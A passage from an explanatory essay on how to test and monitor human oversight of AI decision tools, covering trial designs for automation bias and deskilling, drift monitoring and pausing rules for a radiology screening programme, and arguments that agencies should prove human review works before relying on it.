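In this example, the immediate effect is a gain of 8 percentage points, from 85% without the AI to 93% for people using it for the first time. The habituation effect, which compares long-term users with new ones, is a loss of 4 points. Together they give a global effect of a 4-point gain, and a trial comparing permanent users with non-users would measure only this total. The skilling effect, which compares people who have lost the AI with people who never had it, is also a loss of 4 points. That loss would be evidence of the deskilling that the Polish colonoscopy study could only suggest.

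If an AI helps at first and then helps less, the network might schedule refresher training or show the output only on cases where it is most useful. If it does harm at first and helps later, reviewers should practise on old cases before they use it on patients. The figures don't explain reviewers' behaviour, though. The same loss could occur because reviewers increasingly follow the software's advice or because they increasingly ignore it, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews.

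A "stepped double wedge" design randomly assigns some reviewers to use the AI throughout and some never to use it. Others start or stop using it at staggered times. The AI must stay the same during the trial. For reviewers without it, the software can run silently and record what it would have shown them.

Many trials instead decide at random for each case whether the reviewer sees the AI, so every reviewer uses it less than they normally would. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simplified models, reviewers agree with the AI more often the more they use it. If the AI is right 95% of the time and constant use would eventually raise agreement by 10 percentage points, a long trial that shows the AI in half of the cases underestimates the AI's effect on accuracy by 4.5 points.

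The double wedge needs many reviewers. In simulations of growing automation bias, it took at least 175 reviewers to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment when the bias was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. If colleagues in different groups influence each other by talking about the AI, whole sites may also have to start and stop using it together. A single hospital with 12 radiologists is better off repeating its fixed test every six months with fresh cases. This won't separate the AI's effect from other changes, but it will show whether detection has fallen.

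### Monitoring and rules for pausing

The AI can get worse between tests even if nobody changes it. A new scanner might produce slightly different images, or the hospital might start treating an older population. This is called drift, and some signs of it appear long before patients' outcomes are known.

Suppose the hospital reads 1,000 scans a month. The AI should mark about 58 of them, and chance alone will rarely take the number below 36 or above 81, so a month with 95 marks is a reason to investigate at once. But the AI misses only about one patient a month. If that doubled, the hospital could need a year of scans to distinguish the change from bad luck, plus the time it takes for the missed patients to fall ill. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality, but a sudden change in it means that the software, the cases or the reviewers have changed.

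Differences between groups take even longer to appear. Green recommends that agencies track overrides to check for racial disparities, which they can do from their own records. If reviewers override low risk scores twice as often for one group, someone should read those files, because the reviewers might be prejudiced or might be correcting a bias in the scores.

All this monitoring needs someone to do it. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for writing down who does what. It has one part for the task, one for the oversight of the task, and one for the process of oversight, which runs through monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The last two parts need separate entries for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The systemic entries for the screening programme might look like this:

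| Part of the template | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Software marks scans and radiologists decide on recall. The main harms are missed patients and needless recalls. |
| Oversight | A senior radiologist and a safety officer have a day a month for it and the authority to suspend the software. |
| Monitor | Number of marks, results on inserted cases, and overrides by type of error and patient group |
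| Assess risk | Estimate how many patients a change could affect, and how badly |
| Decide | Apply the limits agreed before launch, and record the reasons |
| Intervene | Restrict or suspend the software, tell the radiologists, and report to the vendor |

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave it to the other. The study did not test whether organisations that fill in the template catch more errors, and a hospital could easily complete it without freeing a day of anyone's time.

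The limits for pausing the tool should exist before launch. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that, in hindsight, people can justify almost any form of oversight as the best possible one. A manager who has just spent a year introducing the software is also badly placed to decide what counts as failure. The programme might adopt rules such as these:

- If the number of marks leaves the expected range, the safety officer investigates within a week.
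- If the vendor updates the software, radiologists don't see the new output until it has passed the test set.
- If assisted radiologists find fewer patients than they do unaided, the hospital switches off the marks until it has changed the workflow.
- If detection is clearly worse for one patient group, the hospital stops using the AI for that group.

Each detection rule has to specify a number of cases as well as a limit. With 96 missed patients, a fall of five points could easily be due to chance, and a hospital that paused the software after every such fall would soon stop taking the rule seriously. The hospital also needs enough radiologists to read the scans while the software is off, or the people in charge will hesitate to suspend it, whatever the rule requires.

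### Who has to prove that review works

Green argues that government agencies should have to investigate whether human review works before they introduce it. Most organisations investigate only after something goes wrong. Green's argument starts from evidence that people generally oversee algorithms badly, and the EDPS likewise warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. A rule requiring human oversight then also does harm, because it reassures the public about software that may be unfit for use and shifts blame from the agency's leaders to its front-line staff.

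Green gives the example of Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green also cites a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use risk scores in sentencing, provided the scores did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green objects that scores can improve sentences only if they change some of them.

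Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. It would test members of the public first, because they are cheap to recruit, and then the professionals. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would decide whether to approve the system. Until the agency produced the evidence, everyone would assume the oversight did not work.

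An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, similarly called for the assessment of high-risk systems to include randomised trials of oversight. Article 14 of the adopted Act requires that people can oversee these systems effectively, but doesn't mention trials.

There is a strong case for putting the burden on the agency, since it chooses the software, sets the caseload and holds the data. However, results from members of the public may not predict how professionals behave. In the aircraft experiment, members of the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the military cadets did. Green also accepts that good oversight can't make up for a system that is unjust even when it is accurate, so passing the test is not enough to justify using a system.

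The most obvious objection to testing is its cost. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that empirical tests require money and research expertise, that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. A national screening programme can spare eighty hours of radiologists' time, but a small clinic would struggle to. Small organisations that use the same product could design the test together and share a test set, with staff at each organisation reading part of the set. Testing can also delay a tool that would help people. An agency can limit the delay by introducing the software in stages, with the order chosen at random, and using the rollout as the trial.

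A harder objection to answer is that many decisions, such as whom to hire, have no true answer to score against, and that definitions of fairness conflict. But an agency can still plant known errors. For example, it could take a closed benefits file, give the software another person's claims history, and see whether the caseworker notices that the score doesn't fit the file. The fault in Allegheny County was similar, because researchers could recognise a miscalculated score without knowing what would happen to the child.

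Planted errors test whether reviewers read the file and act on what they find, but not whether a reviewer who disagrees with a properly calculated score is making a better decision. To test that, the agency could give a sample of overridden and accepted cases to experienced colleagues who know neither the score nor the original decision. If those colleagues often disagree among themselves, the agency has no sound basis for claiming that its reviewers make the software's decisions more accurate.
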